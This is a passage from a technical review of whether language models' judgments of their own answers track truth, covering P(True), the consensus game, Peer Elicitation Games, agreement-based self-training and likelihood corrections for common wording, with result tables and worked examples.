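| Qwen3-8B | 0.506 | 0.710 | 0.716 | **0.794** | 0.633 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.520 | 0.727 | 0.677 | 0.822 | **0.587** |

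The bold figures are for models judging their own answers. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers, but it did worst on its own answers. Subtracting the column and row averages adjusts for the quality of each judge and the difficulty of each model's answers. After this adjustment, the bold figures average 0.007 lower than expected if judging oneself made no difference. So the table shows no advantage in self-judgment, though five models are too few to rule out a small one.

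Training didn't give models a clear advantage in judging their own answers either. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which of their own and each other's MMLU answers were correct. On Llama's answers, Qwen reached an AUROC of 0.875 and Llama reached 0.788. Qwen is better at MMLU, so it more often knows the right answer. To remove this benefit, the researchers also had the models predict from the question alone whether the answer would be correct. Qwen then predicted Llama's results with 78.2% accuracy, and Llama predicted its own with 77.6%.

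A record of past performance helped more. Qwen3-8B, trained on graded answers from eight models, judged Llama3-70B's answers with an AUROC of 0.849, against 0.584 for Llama's own P(True). It used the wording of the answers as well as their content. But only the Qwen judge was trained for the task, so the gap mostly shows how much training on graded answers helps. The comparisons with equal training are better evidence about self-knowledge.

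An outside judge may also do well simply because it resembles the model it is judging. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this with 21 open models of up to 405 billion parameters. They used each model's probabilities to measure how strongly it preferred one sentence or word over another, then asked it directly, for instance which of two sentences was better English. If a model had special access to its own probabilities, its replies should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a near-identical model, such as one differing only in its random starting weights.

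Tests of grammar and word prediction showed no such effect. In the grammar test, the correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. More similar models tended to predict each other better, but being the same model added nothing further. However, the probabilities in these tests reflect what a model would write rather than whether a factual answer is true.

The best evidence for self-knowledge about factual answers is the small advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found where models differ in which questions they get right. On trivia, the advantage was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, and a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, also showed it. It was absent in the early layers and grew in the deeper ones, which would fit a signal that depends on whether the model has retrieved a fact. The signal may still have no effect on a model's verdicts.

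Other experiments find that a model has an advantage over other models in predicting its own behavior, rather than its correctness. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts predicted them better than other models trained on the same behavior. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its choices helped predict its behavior more than explanations by other models did, even stronger ones. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model could predict itself well in the earlier experiments without observing its own processing, because the predictor and the model it predicts have the same learned concepts. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

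Even a clear advantage wouldn't show that the model monitors itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a self-report must also represent something about the model's own state, such as the fact that it guessed an answer. A judgment that a film review is positive depends on internal activity, as any output does, but nobody would call it introspection.

They also reexamined an experiment in which models had learned to predict labels computed from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models or better. When the researchers changed the labels so that they no longer followed the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always guessing the most common label. So the models didn't need access to their internal activity to succeed in the original experiment.

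On this evidence, a model that judges its own answers well probably relies mostly on knowledge of the subject and a sense of which questions are hard. Its acceptance of an answer can therefore be useful evidence that the answer is true, but another model with more knowledge may judge the answer better.

### Do detectors track consistency or correctness?

P(True) could also be high because the model gives the same answer however you ask, whether or not that answer is true. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested how much methods for detecting false answers pick up this consistency. They ran 16 older open models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks and took the option a model gave the best score as its answer.

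They asked each question repeatedly with small changes to the prompt: 50 orders of the six example questions for TruthfulQA, 20 orders of the answer options for Med-HALT (medical questions), and 10 paraphrases for Wiki-FACTOR (facts from Wikipedia). They called an answer consistent if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt gave the same choice at least 80% of the time.

Overall accuracy did not show how often the models changed their answers. On Med-HALT, Llama2-13B-Chat was right about 35% of the time, and its accuracy barely changed between versions of the prompt. But it changed its answer at least once on 61% of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy and changed its answer on 31%.

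On TruthfulQA, by contrast, most errors were consistent. Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently chose Rosa Parks when asked who first refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the civil rights movement. The benchmark's answer is Claudette Colvin, who had refused nine months earlier.

Ganesh and colleagues then compared four detection scores. Three used the likelihoods of the options or the model's internal activity. The fourth, SelfCheck, asked "Is the above statement correct?" and used the probability of "Yes" as the score, which is essentially P(True). For each of the 16 models, they computed the average score of its correct answers and of its incorrect answers, then tested whether the difference was reliable across models. They did the same for consistent and inconsistent answers.

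On the three main benchmarks, the scores differed significantly (at the 5% level) between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of 12 tests, but between correct and incorrect answers in only 6. On TruthfulQA, all four scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers, but none did between correct and incorrect ones. One would expect this if the scores measure uncertainty, since a model may be quite certain of a popular myth.

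The paper's conclusion that detectors track consistency rather than correctness is too strong for SelfCheck. Its scores differed significantly between correct and incorrect answers on Wiki-FACTOR (p = 0.001) and Med-HALT (p = 0.003), and on Wiki-FACTOR the difference by consistency was less clear (p = 0.058). The p-values don't measure the size of these differences. Averaging scores within each model discards information, so the detectors could be better at judging individual answers than these tests suggest.

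The results support the narrower conclusion that a high P(True) can be informative when a model's errors vary from one attempt to the next, but is much less informative when the model makes the same error every time.

### Reinforcement learning and guessing

Most models that people use now have been trained further since learning to predict text, often with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on the outputs that earn the most reward, which makes a model look overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues tested models trained in this way on human preferences and found that their calibration looked very poor.

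A single temperature of 2.5 corrected most of the poor calibration after reinforcement learning on three sets of questions. With two options, this temperature raises the odds to the power 1/2.5, so a probability of 99% becomes about 86%, while 50% stays the same. For a judge that says True or False, the correction doesn't change the ranking of answers or any verdict at a 50% cut-off. Poor calibration after reinforcement learning therefore doesn't show that a judge has lost its ability to tell true answers from false ones, or that the generating and judging modes agree any more or less than before.

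That experiment was small, and they warned that more intensive training could distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix. The 2025 figures for P(True) don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but they show that calibration error varies widely among models with later training, from 0.042 for Phi-3-mini to 0.200 for Llama3-70B.

Scoring affects whether a model acts on its uncertainty. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know" rewards guessing. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and declining earns none. If the test instead subtracts a point for each wrong answer, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. A model trained under the first rule could have a good estimate of its chances and still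 answer every time.

A model's guessing rate is the number of questions it answers wrongly divided by the number it either answers wrongly or declines. A low rate doesn't by itself mean that the model can tell which of its answers are wrong, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. We also need to know how many right answers the model gives up by declining. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment comparing ways of getting small models to decline trivia questions. The table shows its results for Gemma-2-9B as percentages of questions, along with the guessing rate calculated from them.

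| Version of Gemma-2-9B | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.0 | 22.0 | 0.9 | 96% |
| Trained to decline questions it had got wrong | 64.3 | 6.9 | 28.8 | 19% |
| Declines when its samples disagree | 74.0 | 11.3 | 14.6 | 44% |
| Trained to check its own consistency | 74.3 | 9.7 | 16.0 | 38% |

Correct answers fell by almost 13 points in the version with the lowest guessing rate, but by less than 3 points in the version trained to check its own consistency, which still more than halved the wrong answers. This second version answers the question, answers a related one, then answers the original again, and declines if its two answers to the original conflict.

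This method needed graded answers for training. Altinisik and colleagues kept only examples in which the model's first answer was right and stayed consistent, or was wrong and did not stay consistent. They discarded cases where the model was consistently wrong, so it had no training examples of declining to give a wrong answer that it repeats.

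## The consensus game

The models that Altinisik and colleagues trained declined to answer when their own answers conflicted, whereas Jacob and colleagues try to resolve such conflicts. Without changing the model's weights, their consensus game adjusts the scores from the generating and judging modes until the two agree, then returns the answer they agree on. The game is a fairly direct test of whether agreement is a guide to truth, because if it is, creating more agreement should make answers more accurate.

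### Rules and payoff

The game has two players, a generator and a judge (called the discriminator in the paper), and a fixed list of candidate answers. Each round starts with a fair coin toss that sets a label, "correct" or "incorrect". The generator sees the label and picks a candidate. The judge sees only the candidate and guesses the label. Both players earn 1 point if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

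Let π_G(y | v) be the probability that the generator picks answer y when the label is v, and π_D(v | y) the probability that the judge guesses v on seeing y. Both players then have the same expected payoff:

u = ½ Σ_v Σ_y π_G(y | v) × π_D(v | y)

Suppose the question is where Barack Obama was born. If the generator picks "Honolulu" for the label "correct" and "Nairobi" for "incorrect", and the judge matches each city to the same label, the payoff is ½ × (1 + 1) = 1, the highest possible. The payoff is still 1 if both players swap the cities, so that "Nairobi" stands for "correct" and "Honolulu" for "incorrect". In both cases, neither player can gain by changing only its own policy, so each pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium.

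Jacob and colleagues give the Nairobi example themselves. It works because the payoff depends on whether the players share a code, not on where Obama was born, so a false code scores as well as a true one. The players can also get stuck without a code. If the generator always picks "Honolulu" and the judge always guesses "correct", their payoff is ½, and again neither can do better alone.

In *Truth or Deceit?*, Zhang, Zang and Kainz (2024) count the equilibria in a variant that rewards the players for ranking the candidates in the same order. With n candidates, there are n! rankings to agree on. A question with four options has 24 rankings, and only 6 put the right answer first, so players who settled on one at random would be right a quarter of the time, no better than guessing.

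### The starting policies

To avoid false equilibria, Jacob and colleagues penalize each player for moving away from an initial policy, which they take from the language model. The generator's payoff becomes

u_G = ½ Σ_v Σ_y π_G(y | v) × π_D(v | y) − λ × KL(π_G, π_G¹)

where π_G¹ is its initial policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The judge's payoff has a penalty of the same kind.

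The initial generator isn't simply the model's likelihood for each answer. The model scores every candidate twice, once after the prompt "Answer:" and once after "Incorrect Answer:". The initial policy is proportional to

P(y | v) / (P(y | correct) + P(y | incorrect))

A candidate that is likely after both prompts, perhaps because it is a common phrase, loses its advantage. A similar correction to the initial judge compares each candidate's probability of being correct with those of the other candidates.

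The players then adjust to each other over thousands of rounds. Once they settle, the generator's policy satisfies

π_G(y | v) ∝ π_G¹(y | v) × exp(π_D(v | y) / 2λ)

and the judge's policy satisfies the same equation with the roles exchanged. Each player therefore starts from what the model already favored and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the other player's support. With λ = 0.1, the value in the main experiments, that factor ranges from 1 to about 148.

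Suppose the candidates are Honolulu and Chicago, and the model wrongly favors Chicago as Obama's birthplace. To use invented numbers, both initial policies give Chicago 60% as the correct answer and Honolulu 60% as the incorrect one. After 5,000 rounds of the paper's update rule, both players give Chicago about 99% as the correct answer. Agreement on Honolulu is also an equilibrium, even with the penalty, and the players don't reach it only because they start closer to agreement on Chicago. If they had started at 60% for Honolulu, they would have ended at about 99% for Honolulu. The game turns a slight shared preference into near certainty, whether or not the preference is right.

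The outcome is different when only one mode is wrong. If the generator starts at 60% for Chicago and the judge at 80% for Honolulu, both end up strongly favoring Honolulu. Consensus can therefore correct one mode's error if the other mode favors the right answer more strongly. It cannot correct an error that both modes make, and it removes the low confidence that might have warned a user.

### What agreement added to accuracy

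Jacob and colleagues tested the game on LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which Meta released in early 2023 and are now outdated. Besides MMLU, the tests included ARC (school science questions), RACE (reading comprehension from English exams) and HHH (200 questions about which reply is more helpful, honest and harmless). The table gives accuracy in percent. The "renormalized generator" and the "judge" are the two policies before any play. In the last two columns, answers are ranked by each player's final policy.

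| Test and model | Raw generator | Renormalized generator | Judge | Consensus (generator) | Consensus (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 7B | 30.4 | 30.5 | 40.4 | 39.4 | 39.9 |
| MMLU, 13B | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 44.9 | 45.1 |
| ARC-Easy, 7B | 68.2 | 69.5 | 52.5 | 71.6 | 71.5 |
| ARC-Easy, 13B | 71.2 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 76.1 | 76.4 |
| ARC-Challenge, 7B | 47.3 | 56.5 | 42.7 | 58.7 | 58.3 |
| ARC-Challenge, 13B | 51.9 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 61.1 | 61.4 |
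| RACE-Middle, 7B | 57.7 | 60.4 | 51.5 | 63.2 | 63.5 |
| RACE-Middle, 13B | 60.1 | 64.8 | 58.3 | 67.9 | 68.6 |
| RACE-High, 7B | 46.4 | 53.1 | 46.0 | 56.3 | 56.4 |
| RACE-High, 13B | 47.9 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 62.1 | 62.8 |
| HHH, 7B | 59.3 | 67.4 | 70.1 | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| HHH, 13B | 60.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 |

Averaged over the twelve rows, the final judge beat the raw generator by 7.9 points but beat the better of the two initial policies by only 1.6. On ARC-Challenge, renormalizing the generator raised the 7B model's score from 47.3 to 56.5, and the game then added about 2 points, bringing it to 58.7. On MMLU, the 7B judge alone scored 40.4, slightly more than either consensus score.

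That second comparison is a little unfair, because knowing which initial policy is better requires graded answers. The judge was better on MMLU and HHH, and the renormalized generator was better on ARC and RACE. Consensus used no graded answers, but it matched or beat the better policy in ten rows and came within half a point in another, so it helped avoid relying on the wrong mode.

The exception is HHH with the 13B model, where the judge scored 69.2 and consensus 61.1. The generator was weak here, and agreeing with it made the judge worse. Jacob and colleagues got 70.6 by changing the penalties so that the judge stayed close to its initial policy while the generator moved freely. But this required knowing that the judge deserved more trust, which can't be learned from the agreement between the players.

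It is also unclear how much of the remaining gain required a game. One baseline multiplied the two modes' raw scores and did barely better than the raw generator on most tests. No baseline multiplied the two renormalized scores, which would have shown whether a simple combination works as well as the game. On ARC-Easy, the LLaMA paper had reported 72.8 for the raw 7B generator, higher than the consensus result.

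Shared bias should matter most on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions. Each method chose among ten sampled answers, and an answer counted as true if its wording overlapped more with the true reference answers than with the false ones. This metric is crude because a myth and its denial can share nearly all their words. With the 13B model, greedy decoding (always writing the likeliest next token) scored 33.05, the judge 39.05 and the consensus generator 39.83, with a standard deviation of 2.20 over five runs. The consensus judge scored 38.63. Nearly all of the improvement came from the judging mode, and the data don't show that agreement added anything. With the 7B model, consensus gained only about a point over greedy decoding, and the renormalized generator did slightly better.

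Jacob and colleagues point out that consensus scores on TruthfulQA rose with model size, whereas scores on this benchmark had tended to fall as models grew. However, the judge's score also rose without the game, from 34.17 to 39.05. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the consensus judge scored 15.1 and 23.0 for the two models, compared with 14.7 and 22.5 for a majority vote over the same 20 sampled solutions. Those differences are about one standard deviation.

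Zhang and colleagues report that the two modes of these early models disagreed on 46 to 69% of questions, depending on the test and the model. The game has less room to improve a newer model whose modes already agree more often.

### Paying several judges

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, object that the consensus game can reward a judge for abandoning its correct verdict when the generator presents a wrong answer as correct. Their alternative, Peer Elicitation Games (PEG), uses several judges built on different models. The judges' rewards depend on one another's reports rather than on agreement with the generator, and the generator learns from their majority vote.

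PEG takes its payment rule from Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*. The rule splits a batch of answers into two halves. For each half and each pair of judges, it counts how often both accepted an answer, how often both rejected it, and how often they split each way. It then computes the determinant

(both accept × both reject) − (only the first accepts × only the second accepts)

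and multiplies the determinants from the two halves. A judge's pay is the sum of these products over all its peers.

Suppose each half has two correct answers and two wrong ones. Two accurate judges have a determinant of 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4 in each half, so their score is 4 × 4 = 16. If one judge accepts everything, the determinant is zero, and so is the score. This solves the problem of the judge that always agrees, since high agreement now scores well only if the verdicts vary together.

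It doesn't solve the Nairobi problem. A judge that reverses every verdict has a determinant of 0 × 0 − 2 × 2 = −4 with an accurate peer, and the product over the two halves is again 16. The guarantee in Chen and colleagues therefore makes an exception for any "permutation of the truth". To rule out reversed verdicts, PEG keeps each judge near a starting policy assumed to be truthful. As in the consensus game, the information about which label means "true" comes from the starting point.

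Chen and colleagues tried PEG with three judges of about 7 billion parameters each. They also reran the consensus game on the same models, which are newer than LLaMA. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column is for the best single judge before PEG, and the others are for majority votes of the three models.

| Test | Raw generator | Judge | Consensus game | PEG | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
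| ARC-Easy | 88.2 | 84.2 | 88.6 | 91.8 | 90.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.0 | 70.7 | 77.5 | 87.0 | 82.9 |
| MMLU | 60.0 | 50.8 | 59.7 | 70.7 | 62.7 |
| GPQA | 18.1 | 9.2 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 17.4 |

The consensus game added almost nothing to the raw generator here, though proponents of a rival method did this rerun. PEG did better, beating the best single judge by 1 point on ARC-Easy, 4 on ARC-Challenge and 8 on MMLU. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, every method scored below the 25% expected from guessing. That suggests a problem with the prompts or the scoring, so I would give the GPQA row little weight.

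PEG's gains on ARC-Challenge and MMLU are substantial, but it isn't clear that the payment rule caused them. The two weaker judges improved the most, rising from 42% and 46% to about 69% on MMLU. The baselines don't include a simple average of the three judges' probabilities, which might also have let a confident, accurate judge outweigh two unsure ones.

### Does the guarantee need independent errors?

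Chen and colleagues prove that each judge earns the most by reporting truthfully, whatever the other judges do. "Truthfully" here means that the judge reports its own private verdict, even if that verdict is wrong. A judge that has learned the false claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis is truthful when it accepts the arthritis answer.

This guarantee of sincerity doesn't require the judges' errors to be independent, so it holds even if they all believe the same myths. Kong derives it from the fact that garbling a verdict before reporting it can't strengthen its statistical connection to a peer's reports. The proof assumes that the tasks are alike, that the judges don't communicate, and that each judge turns verdicts into reports the same way on every task.

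Sincere reports need not be true, but Kong also proves that, with at least three informative judges, the payments rank judges by how closely their reports track the truth. The proof assumes that, once the true label is known, one judge's report gives no further information about another's.

A small example shows what goes wrong without it. Suppose each half of a batch contains two correct answers, one obvious error and one popular myth. Judge A gets all four right. Judges B and C each make one mistake, accepting the myth. The determinant is 2 when A is paired with either of the others, and 3 when B is paired with C. Multiplying the determinants from the two halves and adding the results across partners gives A a score of 4 + 4 = 8, while B and C each score 4 + 9 = 13. The most accurate judge scores lowest, and it would score 18 if it accepted the myth too.

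This doesn't contradict the proof of sincerity, which applies only to judges that treat all their rejections alike. But PEG's update rule adjusts a judge's probabilities separately for each answer, so it could push A towards accepting the myth without changing A's other verdicts. Only the constraint on how far a judge may move from its starting policy would limit this shift.

Chen and colleagues assume that the judges are independent, and consider this natural because the judges run separately. Running separately prevents communication, but two models can still have learned the same myth from the same text. Chen and colleagues also used judges that were not very diverse. One was the same Qwen model that served as the generator, and another was a DeepSeek model built on Qwen.

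Models from different companies also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong options at random. Errors were more alike between models from the same company and, even after accounting for company, between more accurate models. Replacing PEG's judges with stronger ones could therefore make their errors less independent. Some of the overlap may come from wrong options that are tempting for anyone, but that would violate the independence assumption just as much.

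Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether pooling answers helps. They collected 25 answers to each question from each of five models and compared five ways of combining the 125 votes. None consistently beat a single answer across commonsense, factual, expert-level and forecasting questions. The models' choices were also correlated on a task with no right answer, in which each model had to choose A, B, C or D after reading a random string of characters. Shared knowledge can't explain this, so the correlation must come partly from other similarities.

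These results cast doubt on PEG's independence assumption, especially for popular misconceptions. They don't show that PEG fails, because its judges do more than vote. A fair test would run PEG on questions that its judges tend to get wrong in the same way, such as those in TruthfulQA, which Chen and colleagues did not include among their benchmarks.

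## How common wording distorts measured agreement

The consensus game and PEG both try to remove disagreements between or within models, but it is hard to measure how large those disagreements are. One reason is that the generating mode's scores depend partly on how common a phrase is, so a model can give a low likelihood to an answer that it would readily accept when judging. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers moved from counting accepted answers to correlating scores, and then tried to correct those scores for how common the wording is.

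### Counting accepted answers

Li and colleagues counted how often a model's verdict matched its own answer on six tasks. One was adding and subtracting numbers of up to five digits. In another, "plan arithmetic", the model had to change exactly one number in an equation such as 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 to make the total 52. The other four were answering trivia questions, rewriting a sentence in a given style, replying harmlessly to a harmful question, and staying in character when a request conflicted with an assigned persona.

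In the arithmetic tasks and the harmful questions, the researchers sometimes asked the model for a wrong or harmful answer. In the other three tasks, the judge chose between two options in random order. For trivia, these were an answer the model had given as correct and one it had given as misleading. In either setup, a judge that always gives the same reply, such as yes, scores only about 50%.

With the first guard, the agreement rate is the same quantity as the payoff in the consensus game. Its weakness is that a model which systematically swapped right and wrong answers in both modes would score 100%.

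The table gives the rates for June 2023, in percent.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.7 | 75.6 | 84.4 | 53.9 |
| Plan arithmetic | 66.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 | 50.2 |
| Persona | 79.6 | 52.0 | 68.0 | 49.0 |
| Trivia | 89.6 | 95.3 | 86.9 | 79.9 |
| Style | 92.6 | 94.3 | 85.7 | 74.6 |
| Average | 79.1 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 59.9 |

Alpaca's average includes the harmful questions, where it scored 51.6%. The other models gave the same stock reply to every harmful question, so Li and colleagues left those questions out of the other models' averages. These models are long outdated, but the spread between tasks is still instructive. GPT-4 scored near chance on personas and near the maximum on trivia.

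Even the 95% on trivia is weak evidence of whether GPT-4 would catch its own mistakes, because the wrong answers in this test were deliberate. For Bruce Willis's real first name, the example pair is Walter, which is correct, and John, which is meant to mislead. A model that can recognize its deliberately wrong answer may still accept one it got wrong while trying to answer correctly.

### Training on the pairs that agree

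Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-30B on its own answers and verdicts, using no reference answers and keeping only the pairs in which the two agreed. They did this for three rounds, each time collecting new pairs from the latest model. The table shows agreement and the quality of the generated answers, both in percent.

| Task | Agreement before | Round 1 | Round 3 | Generating score before | Round 1 | Round 3 |
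|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 62.9 | 82.6 | 96.5 | 66.8 | 71.5 | 72.7 |
| Plan arithmetic | 71.2 | 82.4 | 97.0 | 44.1 | 63.1 | 47.5 |
| Persona | 49.0 | 87.0 | 98.0 | 41.8 | 77.7 | 83.7 |
| Trivia | 79.9 | 92.8 | 96.4 | 66.3 | 67.1 | 67.5 |
| Style | 75.9 | 90.6 | 93.9 | 89.2 | 92.2 | 88.4 |
| Harmful questions | 51.6 | 79.7 | 82.8 | 75.4 | 86.6 | 83.7 |
| Average | 65.1 | 85.9 | 94.1 | 63.9 | 76.4 | 73.9 |

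(Agreement on the arithmetic tasks starts higher here because the model reasoned step by step.)

The first round supports the idea that agreement is a useful filter. Agreement rose by 21 points, the generating score rose by 12, and the judge's average accuracy rose from 80% to 87%. But over the next two rounds, agreement rose by another 8 points while the generating score fell by about 2. On trivia, the task closest to factual knowledge, three rounds raised agreement by more than 16 points but accuracy by only about 1. A control model trained on all its pairs, whether or not they agreed, did slightly better, at 68.4%.

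The strangest case is plan arithmetic, where agreement rose from 82.4% to 97.0% between the first and third rounds while the share of right answers fell from 63.1% to 47.5%. The judge's measured accuracy stayed at 95 to 97% throughout. If it had been that accurate on the model's own answers, it would have accepted nearly all the right ones and rejected nearly all the wrong ones. Since about half the requests were for wrong answers, agreement should then have been roughly halfway between the share of right answers and 100%. That predicts 72% before training, 82% after the first round and 74% after the third. The first two predictions fit the reported rates well, but the third is 23 points too low.

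After three rounds, the model was apparently accepting most of its failed answers. One possible reason is that the judging prompt required only a check of whether the equation held, so an answer could pass even if it broke the rule to change exactly one number. Li and colleagues warn that a model can be consistent when both modes are mistaken, but they conclude that their method avoids this.

### Correlating the two modes' scores

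A count of accepted answers covers only answers the model itself writes. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, which requires the two modes' scores to rise and fall together across many candidate answers, including ones the model is unlikely to write. This matters when people use a model to judge text it didn't write.

Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, can score an answer differently when generating it than when judging it. It answers "Yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals, but "mammal" is an unlikely continuation of "A poodle is a kind of", and its score ranked 554th among the examples in the test. "Fruit" is the most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of", yet the model answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

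In this study, the judge's score for each candidate is the log-odds of "Yes" against "No", and the generator's score is the log-odds of the answer's first token. The correlation between the two scores is multiplied by 100, so 100 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Two accurate modes will correlate just because both score right answers above wrong ones, so the correlation was also computed for right answers alone. For Gemma-2-2B, it was 76.4 over all pairs of a word and a category, such as "poodle" and "mammal", and 54.8 over the right ones. For trivia questions, where the data contained only right answers, it was 19.4.

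RankAlign also introduces a training method of the same name. The method takes two question-answer pairs, checks which answer the generating mode scores higher, and trains the judging mode to give "Yes" a higher probability for that one. This raised the correlation by 31.8 points on average but made some models less accurate. On trivia, Gemma-2-2B's correlation rose from 19.4 to 56.8, while its true acceptance rate fell from 64% to 40% and its mean reciprocal rank fell from 52.8 to 9.6. (Mean reciprocal rank is 100 if the right answer always comes first in the model's ranking and 10 if it always comes tenth.) When the task was to predict the last word of a passage, the correlation rose from 6.1 to 60.0 and the true acceptance rate fell from 91% to 68%.

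Two Llama models lost little generating accuracy on these tasks, so the damage isn't inevitable. Still, common wording may explain some of the judge's lost accuracy. If a right answer has a low likelihood because few people phrase it that way, training the judge to follow likelihood makes it score that answer lower.

### How much rare words matter

White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, measured how rare words affect likelihood, using pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". They generated 67,000 pairs from each of three groups of words, which were common, rare and very rare. One sentence with rarer words was "The jockeys antagonize this reformist."

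Across seven models without chat training, the log probability per word fell by 2.58 on average from the most common words to the rarest. With natural logarithms, that makes each word about 13 times less likely. But the models' accuracy at preferring the grammatical sentence fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points between the common and very rare sets. So a sentence can have a low likelihood because its words are rare, but comparing two sentences with equally rare words still works.

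Rare words also affect the judging mode. When White and Arase asked models to answer Yes or No on whether each sentence was acceptable, accuracy on most kinds of grammar was roughly 2 to 5 points lower for sentences with very rare words. This test covered only grammar, and rare names or technical terms in factual answers could have larger effects.

### A formula that separates belief from wording

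Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked how the two modes' scores would be related if a model were perfectly consistent. One of their examples is a question about the name for a sudden blockage of the heart's blood supply. A good judge should accept both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", but the generating mode will naturally say "heart attack" far more often.

Suppose an agent is unsure which answers are right. Let v be a list that marks every possible answer as right or wrong, and let p(v) be the probability the agent gives that list. A consistent judge reports the agent's belief in an answer y, written p_V, which is the total probability of the lists that mark y as right.

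To generate an answer, the agent draws a list according to p(v) and then picks one of the answers marked right. It picks y with probability π(y | v), which is zero if the list marks y as wrong. If someone asks for a wrong answer, it draws a list in the same way and picks y from the answers marked wrong, with probability π′(y | v). The overall probabilities of saying y in response to the two requests are

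p_G = Σ p(v) × π(y | v), summed over lists that mark y right

p_G′ = Σ p(v) × π′(y | v), summed over lists that mark y wrong

Let w be the average of π(y | v) over the lists that mark y right, weighted by their probabilities. Those lists have a total probability of p_V, so the first sum equals p_V × w. Let w′ be the corresponding average of π′(y | v) over the lists that mark y wrong, whose total probability is 1 − p_V. Then

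p_G = p_V × w

p_G′ = (1 − p_V) × w′

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives the theorem:

p_V / (1 − p_V) = (p_G / p_G′) × r, where r = w′/w

The left side is the agent's odds that y is right. If r is 1, we can calculate these odds from the generating mode alone, by asking for a right answer and then for a wrong one. The table shows this calculation with invented numbers.

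| Answer | p_G | p_G′ | Odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.90 | 0.047 | about 19 | 0.95 |
| Myocardial infarction | 0.05 | 0.0026 | about 19 | 0.95 |

"Heart attack" is 18 times as likely as "myocardial infarction" under either request, so dividing each answer's likelihood under one request by its likelihood under the other cancels the effect of wording. Comparing the raw likelihoods with the scores of a judge that gives both answers 0.95 would suggest a large disagreement where there is none.

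When r = 1, the formula can also be written p_V = p_G / (p_G + p_G′). Jacob and colleagues had used the same expression for the initial generator in the consensus game, so the theorem gives a rationale for that step.

### The term that nobody can check

The ratio r compares how readily the agent says y when it thinks y is wrong and is trying to give a wrong answer with how readily it says y when it thinks y is right and is trying to give a right one. Rodriguez and colleagues set r to 1, reasoning that a common phrase should be common in both situations.

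That is a strong assumption even in the heart attack example. The numbers imply that when the agent thinks "heart attack" is wrong and someone asks for a wrong answer, it says "heart attack" 94% of the time. It could just as well say "stroke" or "broken leg". If it said "heart attack" only 10% of the time, p_G′ would be 0.005 and p_G / p_G′ would be 180. Setting r to 1 would then give a belief of 99.4%, when the actual belief is 95%.

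This error is harmless if r is the same for every candidate answer to a question. The error then adds the same amount to every log score, which changes neither the ranking of the candidates nor the correlation between their log scores and the judge's scores. The 2026 study computes its measures separately for each question, so r only needs to be roughly constant within a question.

But r may well vary. Suppose an agent is nearly sure that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, and gives Chicago a 4% chance and Oslo a 0.1% chance. Only one city can be right, so w is 1 for both, and their likelihoods are 0.04 and 0.001. When trying to name a wrong city, the agent picks Chicago 40% of the time, because Chicago is a natural mistake, and Oslo 0.05% of the time. Dividing each likelihood by the corresponding rate gives odds of about 0.1 for Chicago and 2 for Oslo. The "corrected" score rates Oslo as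 probably right, although raw likelihood had put the two cities in the correct order. The correction can therefore make an implausible answer look credible because it is rarely given even as a wrong answer.

No one can measure r in a real model, because it depends on averages over lists that mark every possible answer, and a language model doesn't contain a consistent probability for each such list. Solving the equation for r with the model's own "Yes" probability as p_V would make the equation hold for any model, however inconsistent. If the corrected score and the judge disagree, the model may be inconsistent, or r may differ between answers, and the scores can't show which. Rodriguez and colleagues concede that r is intractable to estimate even in fairly simple examples, and justify the correction by how well it works in practice.

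The theorem also relates the generating mode to what the agent believes, whether or not the belief is true. An agent that wrongly believes cracking your knuckles causes arthritis would still satisfy the theorem.

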